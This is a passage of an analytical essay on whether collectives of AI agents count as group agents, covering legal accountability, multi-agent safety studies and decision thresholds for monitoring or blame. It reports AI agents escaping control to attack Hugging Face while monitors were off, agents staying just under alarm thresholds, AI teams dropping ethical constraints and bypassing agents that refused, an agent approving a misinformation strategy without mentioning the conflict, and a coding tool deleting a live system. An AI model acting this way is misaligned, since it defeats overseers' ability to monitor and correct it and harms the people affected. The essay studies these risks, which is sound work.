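People can also escape accountability when nobody recognises that a group is an agent. In March 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. As List recounts, an inquiry found that the ferry company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the trial collapsed in 1990. Under English law at the time, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to represent its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and the judge ruled that there was too little evidence against anyone that senior. The company's carelessness was spread across many people, so in effect the law did not cover it.

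A *responsibility shortfall* occurs when the blame that individuals fairly deserve adds up to less than a wrong seems to call for. List and Pettit think the ferry disaster left such a shortfall, and that the company deserved the rest of the blame. Storrs-Fox gives another example in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*. Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk of infection. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed, but each may have played only a small part, under pressure and without understanding the whole situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state is fully culpable.

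Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor groups can be morally responsible. If they are right, once individuals have answered for their own parts in a harm, nobody is to blame for the rest, just as nobody is to blame for a storm. List replies that a company's harms differ from a storm's because they come from the actions of an agent. But he accepts that wanting somebody to blame doesn't prove that anybody is to blame.

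A sceptic could also say that there only seems to be a shortfall because the harm is so large. Two drivers who glance at their phones may be equally careless, even if one kills five people and the other kills nobody. If several people's small mistakes happen to combine into a disaster, each person may deserve only a little blame, and the rest may be bad luck. This is plausible for some disasters but less so for the ferry, because the company's poor procedures made some kind of accident much more likely. Those procedures were a fault in the organisation, even if no single person was responsible for most of it.

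Fining a company can pay for the harm and give its managers a reason to improve safety, whether or not the company is morally guilty, so courts do not need to settle the dispute. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows courts to convict an organisation because of how its senior managers ran it, without first finding any of them guilty.

### A collective without money or officers

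The ferry case supports treating a company as an agent that can be at fault. In the Hugging Face attack, the group most like the ferry company was OpenAI, which has money, directors and lawyers. The agents on the message board had none of these, and OpenAI was shutting down the remaining runs by the time Hugging Face learned who had attacked it, so a court could not have summoned the agents or seized anything from them.

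Such a group may also be hard to deter. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky jobs were near the end of their runs and expected to fail anyway, so threatening to fail them would have had little effect. Reform is easier in one way, because a developer can retrain a model and every later copy will have the change. But the developer has to do the retraining, which is a reason to hold the developer accountable.

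The group is also unlikely to meet List's conditions for moral responsibility, which include the ability to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. The veto that stopped one agent from emailing a dataset's owner is weak evidence that the group could judge its own conduct, because many agents on the same board were breaking into a company's systems.

Lawmakers could give an AI collective a legal status that lets it own money and pay compensation. A 2017 European Parliament report, which List discusses, recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. But a company might then put its riskiest agents into an electronic person with very little money and leave victims to claim against that, in which case the law would be moving liability away from humans.

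List's own proposals are designed to stop people from escaping responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it". Regulators would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to be held responsible or its human representatives took full responsibility for it. Regulators might also require assets or insurance. Where no system is fit to be held responsible, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless.

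Storrs-Fox argues that a group of people and AI agents can understand moral matters through its human members, but is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people in the right roles. A company could therefore become less culpable by removing people from its decisions. He concludes that regulators and corporate leaders should take care over which roles humans hold. He thinks blaming the human staff as a separate group is not enough, because they may have no goals as a group apart from the company, just as its left-handed employees have none.

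On this account, it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's own action, because no person at OpenAI chose it. But people at OpenAI chose to run the tests without monitors, and the company can be at fault for that even if the attack was the agents' action alone.

### Laws that remove the excuse

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal refused to let a company blame its software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. When the airline refused to honour the advice, he took it to a tribunal, where the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it was not responsible. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. It found that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers, and it did not have to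 decide whether a chatbot is an agent.

Refusing to attribute agency doesn't ensure that the right people answer for a harm either. Medsker and Virmani also describe a December 2025 outage in which Amazon's coding tool Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but deleted and rebuilt a live system. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be part of the explanation, but it blames one employee and diverts attention from whoever designed a tool that could delete a live system without asking for approval.

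California has gone further than the Canadian tribunal and removed the excuse by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a court could accept everything Shea-Blymyer said about the attack and still reject it as a defence.

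The statute does not make developers automatically liable. They can still dispute that their system caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it, and they can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. Jurors' intuitions may also help them. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. In their first experiment, people rated how much an AI that chose to hack banks had caused the losses at 80 out of 100, compared with 42 for the user. A juror who thinks this way might find a defendant not liable even without hearing the forbidden argument.

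On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

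California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the public. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people and organisations lost. Boone (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that it also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. These demands make sense against a company but would not against a message board.

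Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Yet in its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes "coordinated actions by hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents" and "swarms" that compromised OpenAI's own systems. It also calls the whole episode "OpenAI's attack". The office's lawyers evidently see no conflict between describing the agents as organised and holding the company responsible for them.

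The complaint calls the attack foreseeable and also alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible because a company can foresee that agents will probably misbehave without knowing how. Describing the agents as a group with aims may even help California's case. As people learn how organised these agents can be, it becomes harder for a developer to say that nobody could have foreseen an attack. If OpenAI had reason to think of its agents only as separate programs, a joint attack by hundreds of them might have surprised it. But a company that expects agents to seek help and pool what they find can foresee trouble as soon as it learns that they share a channel, and OpenAI's responders had found such a channel by 27 June.

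OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That shared awareness could count against OpenAI, since a widely known danger is easier to foresee, but only if the labs had identified it before July. The court has not yet decided whether California's allegations are true.

The evidence so far suggests that treating a collective as an agent weakens human accountability mainly when institutions accept the collective's agency as an excuse. Some people blame humans less when they see a mind in a machine, and this could influence a jury. But the club experiments show that blame for a group and blame for its members can rise together. Courts and lawmakers can also hold a company liable whatever they think of its AI agents.

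It is harder to hold anyone accountable when a collective belongs to no single company. Suppose that agents belonging to 500 owners meet in an online marketplace and together bring down a hospital's booking system, although each owner took reasonable care. Under California's statute, no owner could use their own agent's autonomy as a defense, but each could blame the other 499. The hospital might win nothing, even if everyone agreed that the agents were a mere aggregate, because the difficulty comes from the number of owners. Strict liability would help, but a court would still have to divide the damages among the owners. The marketplace could instead require every owner to pay into a common insurance fund before their agents start trading.

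## How under-attribution hides collective goals behind harmless parts

In the hospital example, each of the 500 owners could probably show that their own agent had passed its tests. An observer who took this as proof that the whole marketplace was safe would be relying on *part-by-part assessment*, which means judging a collective safe because each member passes its own tests. People who see a collective as a set of separate programs naturally reason this way, because they assume that a member that passes its tests is safe and that a collection of safe members must be safe too.

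Passing tests doesn't prove that an AI system is safe, since no set of tests covers everything it might meet. Even if every member of a group is safe on its own, the group may still be unsafe. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a shared folder every night as a backup. It passes its tests because it never sends anything outside the company. Another agent publishes the contents of that folder on the company's website, and it passes because the folder in its tests holds only press releases. Together they publish the customer records. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) count an agent as unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a dangerous program, and show formally that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together.

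We can understand the leak without the idea of a group agent, and a list of the programs that use the folder would have exposed it. Other failures are harder to find by studying the parts, because members may combine their abilities, put pressure on one another, or interact in a way that gives the group a goal of its own.

### Abilities that combine

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony has an emergent capability because it can build a mound and no single termite can. It also has an emergent goal if supposing that it aims to build a mound helps to predict what it does, while supposing this of one termite would not. A group can have either without the other, since it may be able to do something it never tries to do, or steer towards something it is bad at achieving. Each therefore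 needs its own test.

The evidence for combined capabilities is much better than the evidence for collective goals. Researchers showed in 2024 that people can combine individually safe models to do harm. In such cases, though, the goal belongs to the person who combines the models.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of narrower agents. They note that each model is good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. The most capable models are also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have reason to use many cheap specialists. As standard protocols make it easier for agents to find one another and delegate work, each task can go to whichever agent does it best. The network could then do a range of tasks that no member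 could do alone.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work and writes the summary, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Suppose each does its own part correctly 90% of the time and can't do the others' parts. Every agent would score zero if tested alone on a whole report, but the team would succeed about 66% of the time if their errors are independent. If the company then installed a better planner that noticed each failed step and had it redone once, every step would succeed 99% of the time and the team about 96%. A developer who tests only new models would have no reason to retest the unchanged specialists. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better system for distributing tasks could cause a similar sudden jump in a large network, and that people might not recognise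 it immediately.

If Tomašev and colleagues are right, a developer who tests a model alone learns too little about what its release will make possible. The developer also needs to know what the model adds to the agents already in use. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Single models have improved quickly since they wrote, so one model may become generally capable before any network does. But a highly capable model can still do more in a team than alone, so testing it alone would still miss some of what it can help do.

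Tomašev and colleagues address what a network of agents could do, but leave open whether the network would have goals of its own. They expect some agents to form group agents, as people do in companies, and others to trade with each other, as people do in markets. Markets supply a city with food every day without an overall plan. A network of trading agents could likewise have general ability without a collective goal.

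### Teams that drop a constraint

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude models.

Ten of the jobs went to an AI consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another to produce a proposal for a client. The researchers based these jobs on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client wanted to increase a regional bank's market presence and profit margins. Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending and later paid a $335 million settlement. The other two jobs went to software teams. One was to recommend the 50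 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which misinformation tended to attract more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal on business value and on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software jobs, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured views, misinformation, costs and missed cases of sepsis. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

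| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the consultancy jobs more often, and a refusal counted as perfect behaviour. Without the refusals, the gap for Opus 4.1 was still 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, down from 2.92. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also judged the teams' work less ethical, giving it 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

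Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and constraints they did not write into a task tended to disappear. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those who searched the web or projected finances did their part without considering ethics. In the news job, single agents added fixed safeguards, such as filtering out sensational headlines, to a language model's predictions in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on the predictions alone in 37 of 50.

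The second cause was that objections had little effect. When some consultants refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and sent their work to colleagues who were still involved. In one run of the news job, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced strategy, but approved this one without mentioning the conflict.

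An operator who had tested one copy of Opus 4.1 on these jobs would therefore have had a false impression of the team. The study shows a collective effect but not a collective goal, since the business goal came from the client and anyone could have read it in the instructions. The teams look more like group agents when they bypass agents who refused, because they finished the proposal despite the obstacle. Yet each consultant may simply have written to colleagues who were being helpful. A better test would make a different agent refuse each time, including the one that writes the final proposal, and record whether the team always found a substitute.

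The results also varied by model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the news job, both the single agent and the team behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. Teams running on Sonnet 4 showed large gaps, while OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble formatting its emails to colleagues. Improving the members can improve the team, but a developer could not have predicted from single-agent scores that the gap would remain in the news job.

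### Pressure from other agents

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people whose peers all gave the same wrong answer went along with it about 32% of the time. Language models also tend to agree with their peers. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares groups of people with groups of language models and finds that the models moved more strongly towards their peers' answers. This helped when the majority's answer was better than the agent's own and did harm when it was worse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. If this holds generally, the harm may be more common than the benefit.

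*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar pressure in simulated committees. Over repeated rounds, the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator initially opposed it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, later agents followed that agent and overrode plans that met the required standards. A group like this can become confident in a wrong answer without pursuing any goal.

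Developers can test for some of this without a group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a version of Asch's experiment in which a model reads that seven earlier participants, who exist only as text in the prompt, all gave the same wrong answer. But testers have to guess what the other agents in a model's future group will say, and a wrong guess may make the model look more independent than it is.

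Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found a bias that appeared only after agents had interacted. They repeatedly picked two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to choose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and nobody told them they belonged to a population. Even so, each population settled on a single letter, as did populations of 200.

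The populations favoured some letters over others, though we might expect each to have an equal chance. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, the model Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is close enough to half to be chance. Yet populations of the same model tended to settle on M because of how agents reacted to failure. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

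Ashery and colleagues conclude that researchers must test alignment in groups as well as in individuals. Their figures also show that each agent had the bias from the start, in how it would react to experiences that a new agent has not had. A tester could have found the bias by giving a single agent invented memories of such experiences. But the tester would need to know which memories to invent, and the obvious way to find out is to run a population.

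The populations also resisted change. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter, and found that converting the rest took from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 that began in complete agreement on Q switched to M without any such agents. This result is better described as a collective effect than as a collective goal, even though an observer could predict it by supposing that the population wanted M. A ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl just as reliably without having a goal. As far as anyone knows, these populations could reach M only by each agent repeating what had worked and dropping what had not, whereas a group with a goal would find another way if somebody blocked that one.

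Over a longer period, competition may also wear down good behaviour. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. Fewer may turn back next time. Every agent in a market might pass a test of restraint in January, but if their owners keep replacing the ones that earn least, little restraint may be left by December. This is a thought experiment, but it describes a failure that no test in January could detect, even a test of the whole market.

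### Goals that no member has

Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a dangerous collective goal. Each moderation bot on a large social network tries only to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, but together the bots gradually shift users' political views.

A steady drift in users' views would not be enough to show that these bots had such a goal. The drift could be a side effect if the posts they removed happened to lean one way. The network's engineers could test this by restoring those posts. If the drift stopped, there would be little reason to infer a goal. If the bots brought it back another way, perhaps by recommending different accounts, a collective goal would be more likely. The engineers would also have to rule out that slanted content gets more engagement, since each bot would then return to it independently. They could not see any of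 this in one bot's instructions.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later came closer, but an engineer could have found their main aims in individual agents' notes. The clearest example of a system with a goal that none of its parts shares is still the actor-critic system, which has just two simple parts. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a goal in a group of language models. This is weak evidence that no group has one, because researchers seldom block a group's route to an outcome to see whether it finds another. Shen and colleagues, for instance, graded finished work, so they couldn't tell whether a team had pursued an outcome or drifted into it.

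### Harm without a group agent

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no use for the idea of a group agent. The crash of 2010 did great damage although the market had no goal, and prices can spiral upwards without one too. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, agents that sold competing goods drifted into keeping prices high, although nobody had told them to collude or given them a private channel. When collusion was profitable and no market rule prevented it, warnings against it often failed to stop it. Each seller only needed to pursue its own profit and predict that the others would not undercut it.

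A regulator could discover such a problem by running the whole market and comparing its prices with competitive ones. This would be a *system-level test*, which examines a collective as a whole without having to assume that it is an agent. *TrinityGuard* (2026) describes a general version, in which a judge checks whether any state the system passes through breaks a stated safety condition. One condition concerns agents that confirm one another's made-up information, as the four agents in the AI Village did with the list of 93 people. The judge can apply this condition without deciding whether the group believed anything.

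*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, advises organisations to "test the system, not its components". It recommends assembling the agents as they will run in practice and letting them interact over many rounds, because failures between agents often take time to develop. It says testers should begin with a few agents and a small range of permitted actions, then add more as they gain confidence. They should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable agent.

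The sceptic is right about most of the published evidence. Shen and colleagues found the ethics gap by running teams and grading their work, Ashery and colleagues found the bias by running populations, and neither group of researchers had to call the systems they studied a collective agent.

### Groups that adapt

The idea of a group agent becomes more useful once a test has found a problem and people try to fix it. Suppose the social network's engineers detect the political drift, stop the bots from removing certain posts, and find no drift when they repeat the test the next day. If the drift was a side effect of removing posts, the problem is probably solved. But if the bots were working towards it as a group, they may not have found another way to produce it yet, in which case the engineers have approved a system that will bring the drift back within a month.

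Automatic alarms have a similar weakness. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out transactions to avoid a trading halt. They recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret from the agents, as auditors do. If a monitor counts only breaches, a future group that stays just under the limit may look safe.

Repeating the test helps but can't provide certainty. Franco and Gershenson calculate how many situations a tester must check to be right about every possible agent, if the tester can see only what the agent would do in each. For an agent that remembers its last ten inputs, each a digit from 0 to 9, the number is about ten billion. Reading the agent's code does not make the problem easy in general. These are worst-case results, and testers may need far fewer checks for the agents they actually meet. But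 a group of agents can get into many more situations than one of its members, so a clean result from a handful of runs is weaker evidence about a group than about a single agent.

The sceptic can answer that separate agents adapt too. After OpenAI rebuilt its software store in July, new agents soon found another way to exchange messages, though no group had survived to organise them. A tester who expects individual agents to find ways around a barrier will already plan to test more than once. The idea of a group agent adds a different explanation for why a problem keeps coming back. As with the purchasing agents, the cause may lie in how the members respond to one another. If so, retraining the bots one at a time would not stop the drift.

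We can separate the cost of denying that a group has agency from the cost of never testing the group as a whole by comparing three teams of engineers. The first tests each bot alone and never sees the drift. The second tests all the bots together, finds the drift, blocks one cause and moves on. The third also tests them together, but keeps them running after the repair to see whether the drift returns. The second team avoids every harm that comes from interaction alone, such as the crash, the high prices and the consultancy's proposals. Only the third would catch a group that works around the repair. On present evidence, most of the known harm that people blame on overlooking group agency comes from never testing the whole group. Nobody knows how large the remainder is, because it depends on how many AI collectives have goals of their own. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about how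 the harm divides between the two causes, since OpenAI had switched off monitoring that would probably have caught many of the agents individually.

The two problems are connected, however, because testing a whole system takes a lot of work, and people who see only separate programs have little reason to do it. Reid and colleagues point out that adding agents multiplies the number of possible states, and that the same starting point can lead to different results, so testers need many runs. Deciding where the system ends can also be hard, particularly when agents join and leave. A manager whose agents have all passed their individual tests may find the extra work difficult to justify. Suspecting that the agents might act as a group would be one good reason to do it, although the risk of a crash or a leak should be enough.

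Checking for a collective goal may take little extra work if a company already tests how its systems respond to faults. Reid and colleagues already advise testers to record whether a system recovers when they break part of it. Engineers normally welcome recovery because it keeps customers from noticing a fault. But recovery is a warning if engineers have stopped a group from doing something harmful and the group finds another way to do it. Testers could look for this by leaving the group running for a few weeks after each repair.

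## How the costs of the two errors set a threshold for each purpose

Engineers can rarely be certain whether a group of agents has a goal of its own, and watching the group for weeks after each repair wastes effort if it doesn't. They therefore have to decide how likely group agency must be before they act on it. This probability, the *attribution threshold*, depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which in turn depends on how people will use the answer.

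### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a collective is a group agent. Let C_over be the cost of treating an aggregate as an agent, and C_under the cost of treating an agent as an aggregate. Assume for now that correct classifications cost nothing. Treating the collective as an agent is a mistake only if it is an aggregate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Treating it as an aggregate has an expected cost of p × C_under. It is therefore better to treat the collective as an agent when

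p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If overlooking an agent is nine times as bad as imagining one, the threshold is 10%. Elkan points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that it can therefore be best to act as if something were true when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a large card payment. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is genuine but loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%.

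Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the weights they give to the two mistakes vary by clinician and patient. We can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of aggressive prostate cancer passes 10% is in effect judging a missed cancer to be nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an operator who won't monitor a group until it is more likely than not to be an agent is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without thinking about it.

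The rule assumes that there are only two options, that the decision-maker knows both costs, and that one error does not affect another. Real cases often break these assumptions. Engineers can monitor a group lightly, for example, instead of fully or not at all. They may not know the costs, especially if one could be catastrophic. And after many false alarms, they may ignore a real one.

### A screening example

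Suppose a company uses 1,000 AI collectives, of which 10 are group agents and 990 are aggregates. (All the numbers here are invented.) Its engineers have a test that flags 90% of the group agents but also 10% of the aggregates, so it flags 9 group agents and 99 aggregates. A flagged collective has a 9 in 108 chance of being a group agent, or about 8.3%. The chance is low because there are so many more aggregates than group agents.

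The engineers have to decide whether to monitor the flagged collectives more closely. Suppose that monitoring an aggregate wastes 1 unit of money and overlooking a group agent costs 50. Closer monitoring is then worthwhile if a collective's chance of being a group agent is above 1/51, or about 2%. Each flagged collective has about an 8% chance, so the engineers should monitor all of them, even though eleven in twelve are aggregates. Only one of the 892 collectives that passed the test is a group agent, so each has about a 0.1% chance, and the engineers don't need to monitor them more closely.

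A court might later have to decide whether to blame a flagged collective. Suppose wrongly blaming an aggregate has a cost of 10, because the people at fault may escape blame, and failing to blame a real group agent has a cost of 1, because the company can still pay for the damage. The court should then blame the collective only if the probability that it is a group agent is above 10/11, or about 91%. The probability here is lower, so the court should not blame the collective.

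| Policy | Total cost for monitoring | Total cost for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only flagged collectives as group agents | 149 | 991 |
| Treat every collective as a group agent | 990 | 9,900 |
| Treat no collective as a group agent | 500 | 10 |

Vickers and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because a test is useful only if acting on its results is better than treating everybody or nobody. Here, following the flags is better than monitoring everything or nothing as long as overlooking a group agent is between 11 and 891 times as bad as monitoring an aggregate. The company should monitor nothing if the ratio is lower than that, and everything if it is higher. Following the flags saves 351 units compared with monitoring nothing, so the test isn't worth running if it costs more than about a third of a unit per collective. To justify blame, the test would have to be far more accurate,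 flagging fewer than about one aggregate in 1,100 while still catching 90% of the group agents.

This example assigns no cost to monitoring a real group agent, although monitoring an aggregate costs 1. Elkan criticises a published set of data on German bank loans for a similar inconsistency. Its cost table assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases. The monitoring example avoids this mistake if 50 is the net cost of overlooking a group agent, after subtracting the 1 that the company saves by not monitoring it. Counting the cost of monitoring real agents separately would raise all three totals by 10, to 159, 1,000 and 510, without changing the engineers' choice.

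The least certain number in the example is the share of collectives that are group agents. If only one in 1,000 were an agent, rather than ten in 1,000, a flagged collective would have a 0.9% chance of being one, and monitoring it would not be worthwhile. Monitoring flagged collectives becomes worthwhile when the share reaches about one in 450. If the share were above about 15%, the engineers should monitor even the collectives that the test did not flag. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a test's probabilities when the share changes, but it assumes that nothing else about the two kinds of collective has changed. Engineers who developed a test on copies of one model in a laboratory could not safely assume this about a marketplace where AI agents belong to hundreds of owners.

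### One collective, several purposes

The engineers who monitor a flagged collective and the court that declines to blame it do not contradict each other, since both can accept that it has an 8.3% chance of being a group agent. Jeffrey's (1956) *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The same evidence might justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. A realist about group agency can accept this reasoning, because the purpose changes only the sensible way to treat the collective, not what the collective is.

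Prediction often requires no threshold. Suppose the purchasing team has an 8.3% chance of being a group agent, and that only a group agent would make up for a lost member's spending. A forecaster can report an 8.3% chance that spending will recover. A manager who has to set a budget needs a threshold, because the budget must either allow for the recovery or not. We can also predict little from knowing that a group is an agent unless we know its goal. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents that both care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible.

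For monitoring, the threshold depends on what the group can do. Reid and colleagues point out that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. An overlooked goal may do little harm in a group that schedules meetings, but it could do a lot in a group that can move money. The threshold also depends on how well monitoring works. If monitoring prevented only half the damage in the screening example, the threshold would rise from about 2% to about 4%. Vickers and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where doctors should treat patients at lower risk when a drug is more effective.

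The chance that a flagged collective deserves blame is probably well below 8.3%, since List's conditions for moral responsibility rule out some group agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates moral agency from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Companies have legal agency whether or not they have moral agency, and a legislature could likewise let an AI collective sign contracts without assuming that it could be guilty of anything. *How to Count AIs* makes a similar distinction. It uses words like "want" in a "purely behaviorist sense" to predict what AI agents will do, without assuming that they feel anything when a penalty frustrates their goals.

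Users who rely on a group need to know whether it will do what they asked. Suppose a traveller uses a team of booking agents, and the airline cancels the flight. A team that acts as one agent to complete the trip will move the hotel booking too. In an aggregate, the flight agent may find a new flight and leave the hotel on the old date. If relying on an aggregate is three times as bad for the traveller as needlessly checking a real team's work, the traveller should check unless the group is at least 75% likely to be a real team. Even a group that is certainly an agent might not deserve trust, because it could be pursuing another goal, such as the lowest price however inconvenient the trip. The traveller would learn more by changing one booking and seeing whether the team adjusts the others.

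### Who should set the threshold

Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid judging how bad such a mistake would be, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Likewise, a researcher who announces that a collective is a group agent has judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad a mistake would be.

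Jeffrey objected that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to decide what to do. A single verdict on the vaccine cannot suit both a doctor and a vet, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use. Similarly, a verdict of "not an agent" on a flagged AI collective might lead the engineers to stop monitoring it, while a verdict of "agent" might lead the court to blame it. Both the engineers and the court can use the probability of 8.3%.

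Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8.3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8.3%, and so has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he admitted that his view faced serious difficulties and differed from how people ordinarily think of science. Physics textbooks, for instance, state laws without attaching probabilities.

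A more practical reply is that researchers have to make choices that affect the probability before they can report one. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* illustrates this with a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for cancer. Pathologists have classified the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about some of the growths and decided by majority vote. Dioxin looks safer if pathologists count every doubtful growth as harmless, and more dangerous if they count every one as cancer. Regulators who see only the final figures can't undo these choices. After the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

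Researchers who study AI collectives make similar choices. Riedl's tests of the number-guessing groups gave opposite results depending on how he prepared the data and what he compared the groups with. The engineers in the screening example could also make their test stricter, so that it caught only 5 of the 10 group agents but wrongly flagged only about 10 aggregates. A flagged collective would then have about a one in three chance of being an agent. For monitoring, the stricter test would raise the total cost from 149 to about 260. But if overlooking an agent were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the total would be about 35 with the stricter test, 104 with the original one and 50 with no test. No single version suits both purposes, so an engineer who chooses one favours some users over others.

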